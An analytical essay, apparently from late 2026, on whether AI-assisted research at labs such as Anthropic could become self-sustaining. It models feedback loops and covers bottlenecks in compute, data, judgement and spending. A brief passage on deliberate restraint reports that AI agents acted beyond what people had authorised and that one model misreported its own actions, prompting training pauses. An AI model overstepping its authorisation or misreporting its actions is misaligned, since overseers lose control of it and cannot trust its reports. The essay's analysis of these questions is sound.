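| Anthropic's Risk Report | 14 August | Significant, but not yet believed to be 2 times |
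| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | September | At least 1.5 times |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | Before METR's assessment | 1.7 times |
| METR's assessment | 5 November | 1.9 times |

METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR also had data on newer models that Anthropic had not released. Each new model changes the estimated slope for the whole period, and both 1.5 and 1.7 lie within METR's confidence interval. The higher figure therefore does not necessarily mean that research sped up between these statements.

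In the August statement, Anthropic compared its pace with what it would have been without AI, whereas METR's 1.9 compares the current pace with an earlier one. If AI's added help accounts for a factor of about 1.6, Anthropic's claim that AI had not doubled its pace could have been true even in October, though perhaps only by a small margin, because AI's total effect could still have been close to 2.

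The margin matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, based on the assessment and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. Her reading is easier to defend if the threshold concerns the overall pace of progress than if it requires AI alone to have doubled that pace. When the assessment came out, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood against the policy.

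### Is the doubling real?

METR gives several reasons why its estimate may be wrong in either direction. One is that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look fast. But the industry as a whole was already progressing quickly during the baseline period. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October of that year. Nearly all of METR's baseline period falls after the April change. A doubling of the pace relative to those months would therefore be a second acceleration, after the one that came with reasoning models.

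That reasoning holds only if Anthropic shared in the earlier acceleration. If it fell behind its rivals during 2024 and 2025, its baseline could still be low. The figure of 1.4 for all developers suggests that a low baseline explains part of the doubling.

The AECI also mainly measures performance on tasks whose results are easy to check, so Anthropic may have doubled its pace on those tasks while progressing more slowly on work that requires judgement. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and is less sure about broader ones. But METR also saw evidence that the AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world, so the index does not necessarily exaggerate progress.

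The argument for a lasting change depends on the unreleased models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April, it placed that model about one point above the old trend and Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above it, or roughly five months of progress at the old rate. Zvi concedes that one could argue from the public models alone for a single step at Mythos Preview and no other change in the rate, but he thinks the newer internal models rule this out.

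Including unreleased models makes sense because a company uses its best model to improve the next one, whether or not customers can use it. But outsiders cannot test these models, and comparing them with released ones requires dating both the same way. Suppose an analyst dated older models by their release and the newest by the end of training, three months before a normal release. Twelve months on the chart would then cover fifteen months of progress, and an apparent speedup of 1.9 times would really be about 1.5 times.

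The assessment supports Amodei's claim about the summer of 2026 more than the public measures do. The faster period that METR identified began in October 2025, well before the summer, but METR also saw evidence that some growth rates had risen further recently, and lists this among the reasons it may have underestimated the acceleration. A doubling over the year, with some increase towards the end, would support the direction of his claim more than it would support the word "drastically".

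### Other laboratories

METR's estimate covers one company, Anthropic, so it cannot establish that the whole industry has sped up to the same degree. The closest comparison is Google DeepMind's internal index, which has risen about 1.3 times as fast since April 2026 as before. That matches the low end of METR's range for Anthropic, but the change was not statistically significant and covers only about half a year. The two figures are therefore consistent with Google having sped up about as much as Anthropic, or much less.

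OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement. The rating concerns what the model can contribute and does not directly measure how fast OpenAI's models improve. The next level, Critical, has a condition about pace, but it is a fivefold speed-up, far more than the doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic.

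## When AI-driven progress would sustain itself

Even a fivefold speed-up could be temporary. AI can make research faster, but each advance tends to leave harder problems. The pace keeps rising only if AI's help grows faster than the difficulty. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress speeds up even if nobody adds more people, computing power or other outside inputs.

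Fully automating AI research would not be enough to make progress sustain itself. A company could hand all its research to AI systems, and its progress could still slow if good ideas became scarce quickly enough. I. J. Good left this possibility out of his argument for an intelligence explosion.

### A model of the loop

Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by its efficiency, so that when *A* doubles, a company needs half the computing power to reach the same capability. Let *R* be the research effort that goes into improving the software. The growth rate of *A* is then

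*g* = *R*^*λ* · *A*^(−*β*)

The exponent *λ* (lambda) sets how much extra effort helps, and *β* (beta) sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. With *β* = 1, doubling *A* halves the growth rate unless effort rises. The economist Charles Jones published a model of this form in 1995 to describe technology in general.

In AI research, effort does rise with *A*, because the software does some of the research. If *R* grows in proportion to *A*^*φ* (phi), then

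*g* ∝ *A*^(*λφ* − *β*)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Growth speeds up if *λφ* is larger than *β* and slows down if it is smaller. If the two are equal, *A* grows exponentially with a constant doubling time.

In this example, *β* = 1, *λ* = 1.2, the first doubling of *A* takes six months, and the numbers of people and chips stay fixed. People still do most of the research at *φ* = 0.3, but AI does all of it at *φ* = 1, where doubling the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

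| | *φ* = 0.3 | *φ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra research effort when *A* doubles | 23% | 100% |
| *λφ* − *β* | −0.64 | +0.2 |
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 9.3 months | 5.2 months |
| Third doubling | 14.6 months | 4.5 months |
| Tenth doubling | 27 years | 1.7 months |

At *φ* = 1, doubling the effort multiplies growth by about 2.3, but ideas also become harder to find, which halves growth. The net effect is 15% faster growth, so each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. Any number of doublings would therefore fit within about 46 months, or 7.7 times the length of the first. At *φ* = 0.3, the extra effort raises growth by only 28% before the same halving, so software keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

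Economists usually assume that *λ* is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Growth can still accelerate with a lower *λ* if *β* is lower too. With *λ* = 0.6, *β* = 0.5 and *φ* = 1, growth would speed up, but each doubling would be only 7% shorter than the last.

Companies keep adding people and chips. If those additions raise effort at a steady rate and *λφ* is below *β*, growth settles at a constant pace, which is 1 / (1 − *λφ*/*β*) times what it would be without help from AI. A loop with half the strength it needs to sustain itself (*λφ*/*β* = 1/2) doubles the long-run pace, and one with four-fifths of that strength makes it five times as fast.

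### Where the formula stops working

Taken literally, the case with *φ* = 1 leads to infinitely good software in under four years. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers who use such equations expect them to stop matching reality before that point. Software efficiency may have a limit, and each improvement takes time to lead to better research, a delay called the generation time.

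In the example, the fortieth doubling would take less than a day. But a company has to train and test a new model before it can help with the next one. If every generation takes at least a few weeks, only a finite number fit into any period, and capability stays finite however large the gains become. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, infinite growth in a finite time would require the generation time to fall rapidly towards zero. A period of superexponential growth would probably end once developers could no longer shorten the generation time.

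Growth can also be superexponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. If *A* increases at a rate proportional to *A* log *A*, its doubling time keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Even a formula that fails at its limit could hold long enough beforehand to produce large gains. In the earlier example, ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement, would take just under three years.

### The loop as a chain of elasticities

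Cunningham and colleagues break the loop into steps. More efficient algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. Each step has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in its result when its input rises by 1%. The strength of the whole loop is the product of these elasticities, so one weak step weakens the whole loop. If three steps have elasticities of 0.8, 0.5 and 1, a 1% gain in efficiency raises the rate of improvement by 0.4%.

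They then add the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones. Progress accelerates by itself if the total is above 1. In the simple model, the direct effect is 1 − *β* and the loop through AI is *λφ*, so this condition is the same as *λφ* > *β*. Past studies of fields from farming to semiconductors put the direct effect well below 1, so those industries needed ever more researchers to keep a steady pace. AI is unusual because AI systems can do some of the extra research.

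To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it:

return to research × effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research, *λ*/*β*, is estimated by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research inputs. The computing power needed for a given capability had been falling by a factor of about three a year, while staff and chips had each grown about threefold a year, which gives a return of 1.

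They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across the models in Epoch AI's data, a gain of one point takes about 15% more training compute, and they assume that making algorithms 15% more efficient would also add a point. With a return of 1, the loop sustains itself if each extra point adds at least 15% to research effort. Better AI alone would therefore have to double research effort over five points, which is about four months of progress at recent rates.

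The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025. At that time, studies had not established that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and research as a whole speeds up by less than people's productivity does. If AI had only doubled research effort over the same 16 points, the gain would be about 4% per point.

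They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be strengthening. The 9% is an average, and early models contributed little to it. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each of those points would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. OpenAI also reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share may have started very small, but its growth shows that this part of the loop can change quickly.

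### How firm is the 15%?

The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, and published estimates differ. The table uses several of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, keeping their figure of threefold growth in research inputs.

| Estimated yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Extra effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (pre-training of the largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
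| 3 times (pre-training; used in their calculation) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all of training) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times (all of training) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, even the average of 9% would be enough. The estimates cover different periods, so dividing each by the same growth in inputs is crude. Still, the conclusion that the loop is too weak depends partly on which of these figures is right.

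Cunningham and colleagues also suggest using company spending to estimate the gain in research effort. An older study implies that one more ECI point is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. The effect on total research effort is smaller, because it also depends on the share of the research budget spent on running them. If the figure is 30%, the loop would reach the threshold only if that share were above about half. If it is 15%, even spending the entire budget on AI researchers would not quite be enough.

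Companies do not publish this share, but it was probably far below half in 2024, when experiments took most of OpenAI's research computing power and salaries were a large cost across the industry. This supports the view that the loop was weak then. It is weaker evidence about late 2026, because spending has shifted towards agents and the study dates from 2023, before agents could do much research.

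### Narrow gains and growth spurts

The loop needs only the abilities that improve AI algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these narrow capabilities from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Agents could become very good at making training code faster while improving slowly at work that is hard to check. Algorithmic progress would then accelerate by itself, but most users would see much less change. The researchers think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, though a narrow system might discover a method that helps everywhere, such as learning from far fewer examples.

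An acceleration could also be short-lived. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each using half of the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. By Amdahl's law, improving that process can never cut the total computation by more than half, and making it ten times as efficient already cuts the total by 45%. Some processes also have little room for improvement. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, it can become at most twice as fast. A company could therefore pass the threshold for a few months while agents worked through the easiest improvements, then drop back below it.

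Other feedback loops involve money and hardware. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology and chip production. Together, all these loops could in principle make progress self-sustaining even if software alone could not. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their calculation, partly because they expect those loops to be slower.

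### A reproduction number for research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at nearly the same threshold from the theory of delayed feedback. Epidemiologists describe a disease by its reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if the number is above 1 and dies out if it is below. Burtsev's equivalent for AI research is

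reproduction number = *χa* / *σ*

Here *a* is how much a gain in AI capability could raise later research productivity, *χ* (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that remains after the whole process of building the next model, and *σ* (sigma) is how quickly research becomes harder. When the number calculated from these three is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. In the simple model, this number is *λφ*/*β*, which is 0.36 at *φ* = 0.3 and 1.2 at *φ* = 1.

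The fraction *χ* depends partly on the organization around the model. Suppose *a* is 1.5 and *σ* is 1, but slow reviews and failed tests waste 60% of the potential benefit. The reproduction number is then 0.6. If the company learned to check AI-written work efficiently and cut the waste to 20%, the number would rise to 1.2 with the same model. Progress could become self-sustaining without AI reaching any special level of intelligence, and while people were still closely involved.

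In Burtsev's basic model, more staff and computing power speed up research without changing the reproduction number. A well-funded company can therefore progress very quickly below the threshold, while a company above it may see little acceleration at first because gains must go through a full development cycle before they help. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, an extra gain can grow by at most 20% per cycle, or 44% a year, however many researchers the company adds. At that rate, the gain would take nearly two years to double.

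Burtsev also shows that the reproduction number can fall as a field uses up its opportunities. In his reference case, *σ* = 2 / (1 − *x*), where *x* runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of what current methods can achieve. If *χa* stays at 3, the reproduction number starts at 1.5 and drops to 1 when *x* reaches one-third. Acceleration through this loop then ends, unless a new method raises the limit.

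Companies can pass the threshold together even if none could do so alone. Suppose two similar companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published research, tools and departing staff. Their combined reproduction number is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1. Measurements inside a single laboratory, such as METR's at Anthropic, would miss this effect. Burtsev presents his scenarios as demonstrations of the mechanism, not as forecasts, so they do not show which side of the threshold the industry is on.

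### What full automation would change

Cunningham and colleagues' calculation concerns agents that assist people. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, covers a later stage, when AI systems can handle the entire process of AI development. In the simple model, *φ* = 1 at that stage, so progress sustains itself if the return to research, *λ*/*β*, is above 1.

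Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates from past data, including Eth and Davidson's, that software progress does not sustain itself without additional loops. The dispute is about what happens once AI supplies the researchers. Eth and Davidson's illustrative model, as Naam describes it in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles their output, so *λ* = 1. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and others, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assumes that doubling research labour speeds up software improvement by about 2.6 times, so *λ* is about 1.4. With *β* = 1, full automation would be exactly at the threshold if *λ* = 1 and well above it if *λ* is about 1.4.

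The returns in the table above, from 0.8 to 2.1, also lie on both sides of 1, so the evidence fits either a runaway loop or a burst that fades after full automation. The efficiency model could be too pessimistic, because it increases the number of AI researchers but not their ability, or too optimistic, if extra researchers achieve little without more computing power for their experiments.

Even a speed-up that does not sustain itself could be very large before it fades. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* cites a technical note from the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, in which full automation with a return of only 0.7 produces 3.5 years of progress in the first year, with no extra computing power. The simple model gives a similar result. Suppose software had been doubling once a year, and automation suddenly multiplied research effort by ten. With *λ* = 0.7, *β* =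 1 and *φ* = 1, software would at first improve five times as fast as before. It would make about 3.4 years of progress at the old rate in the first year, 2 in the second and 1.4 in the third. These figures depend on the assumed tenfold jump in effort.

### Naam's argument that the loop is far too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam estimated that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to become able to improve itself autonomously, but doubts that this would lead to runaway progress without a major conceptual breakthrough.

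His evidence is mostly about how much of AI's activity turns into research. OpenAI's researchers used 124 times as many tokens per person, and its engineers produced about seven times as much code. Yet researchers ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per person as they had on average in 2025. Without human intervention, OpenAI's models completed only 86% of tasks that would take a person under 15 minutes. A chart from Anthropic showed Claude collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks, but completing none entirely by itself.

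Putting the figure for experiments into the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues gives a result close to Naam's. A 1.6-fold gain spread over 16 ECI points is about 3% per point, a fifth of the 15% needed, so the loop would have to be five times stronger to sustain itself. The match is loose. The 1.6-fold gain covers a shorter period than the 16 points, which makes the loop look too weak, but OpenAI also had much more computing power, which makes the loop look too strong. Counting experiments also misses any improvement in how well people choose and design them.

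In October, Naam extended the argument to large groups of agents. If research output rises with the number of agents to the power of 0.5 (*λ* in the simple model), doubling output takes four times as many agents, and at a power of 0.2 it takes 32 times as many. With *λ* = 0.5 and *β* = 1, even fully automated research would have only half the strength it needs to sustain itself. Naam thinks the clearest experiments on larger teams of agents show even weaker returns, with gains that shrink or stop as the teams grow.

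If research in general behaves like those experiments, adding more agents is very unlikely to create a runaway loop on its own. Naam acknowledges that the data are limited. The experiments also add copies of one model, whereas a real feedback loop would replace that model with a better one every few months. OpenAI used around 10,000 agents, working at the same time for 88 hours, to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This shows that a very large group of agents can solve at least one very hard problem, but it doesn't show how many of them were needed.

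The economics writer Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the wider debate. On Naam's side, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes self-sustaining acceleration less likely but still possible, since every model described here already assumes that *β* is above zero. On the other side, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from unreliable addition in 2023 to solving a famous open problem three years later. If he is right, *φ* could rise so quickly that averages over the past two years would be useless as a guide. But a computer can check a proof with little computation, while a new training method may need a full-size test that takes a lot of it.

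METR's findings are harder to reconcile with Naam's estimate. If the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself, as Naam estimates, it would raise the long-run pace by only 11% to 25%. METR attributes most of Anthropic's speed-up to AI, which implies an effect of about 60%. To produce a lasting effect of that size, the loop would need about three-eighths of the strength required to sustain itself, which makes it less than three times too weak. Naam could still be right if Anthropic got a one-off boost from adopting agents, or if METR's estimate is too high. He wrote before METR published its assessment and relied mainly on data from OpenAI, which may benefit less from its agents than Anthropic does.

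### Why a doubled pace fits either side of the threshold

80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* interprets METR's result as a sign that Anthropic might be about to enter recursive self-improvement. A doubling fits that interpretation, since the pace of progress would have to double on the way to a runaway loop. But a loop with half the strength needed for a runaway would also double the pace, which would then stay constant as long as people and chips keep increasing at the same rate. The generous figure of 9% per ECI point corresponds to a little under 0.6 of the needed strength, enough to make progress about 2.3 times as fast in the long run.

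A one-off change could double the pace too. With *λ* = 1.2, a company that raised its research effort by 80% by adopting agents would at first progress twice as fast. If later models added nothing more, the pace would gradually fall back towards its old value as ideas became harder to find.

Growth in other inputs makes these possibilities difficult to separate. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports sceptics' objection that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing even faster than its capabilities. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up, but companies also buy computing power for experiments and for running agents. An acceleration that depends on ever more computing power is not self-sustaining in Cunningham and colleagues' sense, even if AI makes each unit more productive.

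Another year of the same measurements might not be enough to show whether AI-driven progress is sustaining itself. In the example with *φ* = 1, if people and chips stayed fixed, the pace would rise by 35% in a year, from 1.9 times the old rate to about 2.6 times. METR's confidence interval for the current figure runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to distinguish that rise from no change. Growth in outside inputs would make the rise larger and easier to see, but it would also be another possible cause.

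Better data on inputs would help more than a longer benchmark series. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how fast their algorithms have improved since 2024, and how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running agents. Those figures would show whether the return to research is nearer 0.8 or 2. Burtsev adds the length of the development cycle and the share of AI-made improvements that reach the next model. A company that measured these over several model generations could see whether the reproduction number was rising without inferring it from the slope of a benchmark. Separate scores for narrow and broad capabilities would show whether any acceleration extended beyond tasks that are easy to check.

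The most direct evidence would come from randomised trials of successive models. Cunningham and colleagues point out that existing studies compare work with AI to work without it, whereas whether the loop sustains itself depends on how much an improvement in AI adds. A laboratory could give some research teams its newest model and others an older one, then compare their progress. For models one ECI point apart, the threshold effect is only 15%, which would be hard to detect because even METR's 2025 trial, with 246 tasks, had a confidence interval 37 percentage points wide. For models five points apart, the threshold is a twofold gain, which a trial of moderate size could detect. Researchers might be less reluctant to take part than the developers in METR's follow-up trial, because every team would still have an AI model.

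## What could slow the acceleration

The simple model produced runaway progress only when research effort rose as fast as the number of AI researchers. But researchers, whether people or agents, need computing power, time and good judgement to test their ideas. METR saw no clear bottleneck at Anthropic for the next 12 months. Still, a shortage that barely slows research at twice the old pace could slow it a great deal at ten times the old pace.

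### Computing power for experiments

Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks improvements in software alone could produce an intelligence explosion. In *When AI starts writing itself*, an article on the news site Transformer, he called limited computing power "the strongest objection" to this idea. The strength of the objection depends on how well more researchers can make up for a lack of chips.

Economists describe such trade-offs with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, the kind of formula that Demirer and colleagues applied to software releases. Let *L* be research labour, by people and agents together, and *K* the computing power for experiments, with both equal to 1 today. Research effort is then

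*R* = (*wK*^*ρ* + (1 − *w*)*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

The weight *w* sets how important computing power is, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution. If *σ* is below 1 and the number of chips is fixed, effort has a ceiling no matter how many agents work. If *σ* is 1, the formula becomes *K*^*w* · *L*^(1 − *w*), which has no ceiling. The table weights both inputs equally and keeps computing power fixed.

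| Elasticity (*σ*) | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | None |

In the top row, ten times the labour gives 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. Amdahl's law gives the same result for a job in which half the work becomes ten times faster.

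Epoch AI used an estimate of about 0.7 for American manufacturing to argue that a software-only explosion would end before efficiency improved tenfold. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimates from the wider economy imply ceilings between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

Even an elasticity of 1 weakens the feedback loop. With equal weights, doubling labour raises effort by only 41%, so *φ* in the simple model is 0.5 instead of 1. The example that accelerated with *λ* = 1.2 and *β* = 1 would then slow down, because *λφ* is only 0.6.

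In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of computing power, a company that can easily replace people with chips will shift strongly towards chips. The size of that shift gives an elasticity of 2.58, so labour and computing power look like good substitutes.

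But larger models may need larger experiments, so Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation using the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its biggest models. This time the estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers don't speed up progress without extra experiments.

The estimates conflict because they use different prices for computing power, on which companies spent a growing share of their budgets. If the price is for a given amount of computation, it fell sharply relative to wages, and companies seem to have been replacing people with something cheaper. If it is for a frontier-sized experiment, it rose faster than wages, and they seem to have been paying more for something they couldn't do without.

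Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training. That assumption also fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments, which the second estimate depends on. When they calculated the price of computing power another way, the first estimate fell below the threshold, to 0.89, although with equal weights the ceiling would still be above 300.

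More recent work has not settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the debate relies on weak data. A laboratory could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using agents as the labour to make this experiment cheaper. Alternatively, they suggest asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

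Forethought's best reply to the objection is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Because both inputs double, effort doubles whatever the elasticity, and *φ* returns to 1. The reply fails if experiments have to keep up with the size of the latest models, because greater efficiency does not increase the number of experiments possible at that size.

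Much therefore depends on whether methods that work on small models also work on large ones. Josephson calls this a key crux in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. Forethought also points out that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips for a decade. This made frontier-sized experiments scarcer, but algorithmic progress did not slow.

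Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that pre-training became 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain may come from a few methods that work better with more computing power. Some apparent progress in algorithms would then disappear if training runs stopped growing. In a later article about data, Forethought accepts that algorithms might then improve only half as fast, and that this could prevent a software-only explosion. Estimates of the returns to research ranged from 0.8 to 2.1, and halving them would leave only the highest estimate above 1.

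Forethought considers a ceiling below ten times today's pace implausible, because very capable AI researchers could design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. In a survey, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would speed up sixfold just from making every colleague as good as the best one. Forethought prefers an elasticity of about 0.83 to 1 and expects the ceiling to matter little until labour has grown well over a thousandfold. But in the table, the two cases differ threefold in effort at that point. They are still close with ten times the labour, so the absence of a bottleneck at Anthropic today is weak evidence about what would happen after full automation.

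### The length of training runs

Pre-training the largest models takes months, which limits how soon one generation can help with the next. Forethought replies that companies can partly choose how long a run takes. If a run takes 60 days and better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient, a company can cut the next run to 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to make the model more capable. If every run were a third as long as the last, all of them together would take no more than 90 days.

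In practice, the time spent testing a model and repairing failed runs would not shrink so neatly. The company in this example also gives up about a third of its efficiency gain, measured in doublings, to finish sooner. Forethought concedes that a loop barely strong enough to accelerate might not do so without that third. Companies can avoid some of the wait by improving scaffolds or by running shorter rounds of training on an existing model. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it.

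### The supply of checkable tasks

As models improve, reinforcement learning needs harder tasks that a program can still score. So far, companies have drawn heavily on human expertise. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for use as demonstrations, and start-ups such as Mechanize turn real software into training environments. Examples of good research judgement are much scarcer than examples of code. Adding similar tasks may not help for long, since Alibaba's gains from adding training environments eventually stopped.

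Forethought expects better training data to become harder to produce once models surpass human experts, because AI will have to create examples of work that nobody has yet done. Models might also understand a design they invent less well than the one it replaces. Today's models learned about the Transformer from a vast number of tutorials, discussions and programs written by people, but a newly invented design would have no such material.

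Forethought thinks these problems would slow progress but still allow it to accelerate, because they would lengthen every step by about the same proportion. If each of the first three doublings in the earlier example with *φ* = 1 took 50% longer, they would take 9, 7.8 and 6.8 months, so each would still be shorter than the one before.

The argument requires the handicap to stay constant. In the example, a handicap that grew by 15% per doubling would cancel the acceleration. Nobody has measured whether the handicap grows. In mathematics and programming it may not grow, because it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it.

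Outside AI research, the need for data could be a tighter limit. In the Transformer article, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, argue that AI needs detailed information about the real world as well as reasoning. Davidson answers that AI companies do AI research themselves, so they can produce the relevant examples. This is a good answer for the feedback loop, but gives little reason to expect equally fast progress in medicine or law.

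### Judgement about what to try

People still make most decisions about which questions to pursue, and their time could become the scarcest input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by dividing research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. The two kinds of task are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1. In the model, better technology gets more AI research out of each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

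In a simple case with an elasticity of 0.5 and a fixed number of people, suppose agents can do 90% of the work and only people can do the rest. Even unlimited agents could then make research at most 10 times as fast. If a new model halves the human share, the limit rises to 20 times. A company could therefore add agents for months with little benefit, then speed up suddenly when a model learned to do one of the remaining tasks.

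Poor judgement also wastes computing power, especially when a test needs a large training run. AI companies can study where their agents go wrong in real research and try to train better judgement. Anthropic's test of next steps suggests that models are improving. But the feedback is slow, because a company may not know for months whether a direction was worth choosing.

### Money, chips and electricity

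Growth in hardware has driven much of the progress so far, so a slowdown there could hide an acceleration in research. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, doubling either training compute or algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which adds about 10 points a year. A threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 7. The total of 17 is somewhat above the 14 or 15 points a year that the frontier has gained, but close enough for a rough calculation.

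If training compute only doubled each year, the total would fall by about a third, to under 12 points. Algorithms would have to improve about 1.7 times as fast as before to restore the old pace. That is slightly more than the speedup from AI that METR's estimate implies for Anthropic.

Some slowdown is likely eventually. The world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, more slowly than the largest training runs, so those runs have taken a growing share of the stock, which cannot continue forever. Spending is also limited, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as running out of GDP. An industry that spent 1% of world output and tripled its spending every year would need 81% of world output after four years.

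Limited power supplies and local opposition may slow AI development sooner. Developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after protests from residents. Cancellations over three years came to $85 billion, less than half of what Alphabet alone expects to spend in 2026, so they have probably had little effect on the overall pace.

Revenue from more capable AI can fund more chip factories and power stations, but these take years to build, so they would come too late for a surge in research that lasts a few months. Until they are running, agents and experiments compete for the same chips.

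### Deliberate restraint

Companies can also choose to slow down. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training after agents acted outside what people had authorised. OpenAI began one such pause on 20 September. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

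In late September, OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg (2026) reports that the company was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorisation and told users what it had done. OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, about seven weeks later. Anthropic delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks.

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access and intends to continue until it has adequate safeguards, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. This restriction could eventually delay progress more than the pause did. If it slowed progress by 5%, for example, the delay would reach 11 days after about seven months.

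The pauses were too short to show in the capability trend. At 14 points a year, the ECI rises 0.4 points in 11 days and 1.6 in six weeks. Even at twice that pace, both gains would be smaller than the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 alone, which is 6.5 points wide. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which ran until the end of October, found faster progress over the year as a whole. The pauses may still have slowed development, since nobody knows how far the companies would have got without them.

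How much a restriction slows research depends on what it covers as well as how long it lasts. Withholding a model from customers has little effect if the company's own staff can still use it, whereas suspending internal use takes the agents away from its researchers. A pause at one company also does little to slow the frontier while its rivals continue.

A compulsory wait for the whole industry could have a much larger effect than a single pause, because it would delay every generation. If each generation had to wait for the one before, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would limit a company to at most four to six generations a year, however fast its agents worked. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would allow up to 26.

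## What forecasters predict, and how earlier predictions have fared

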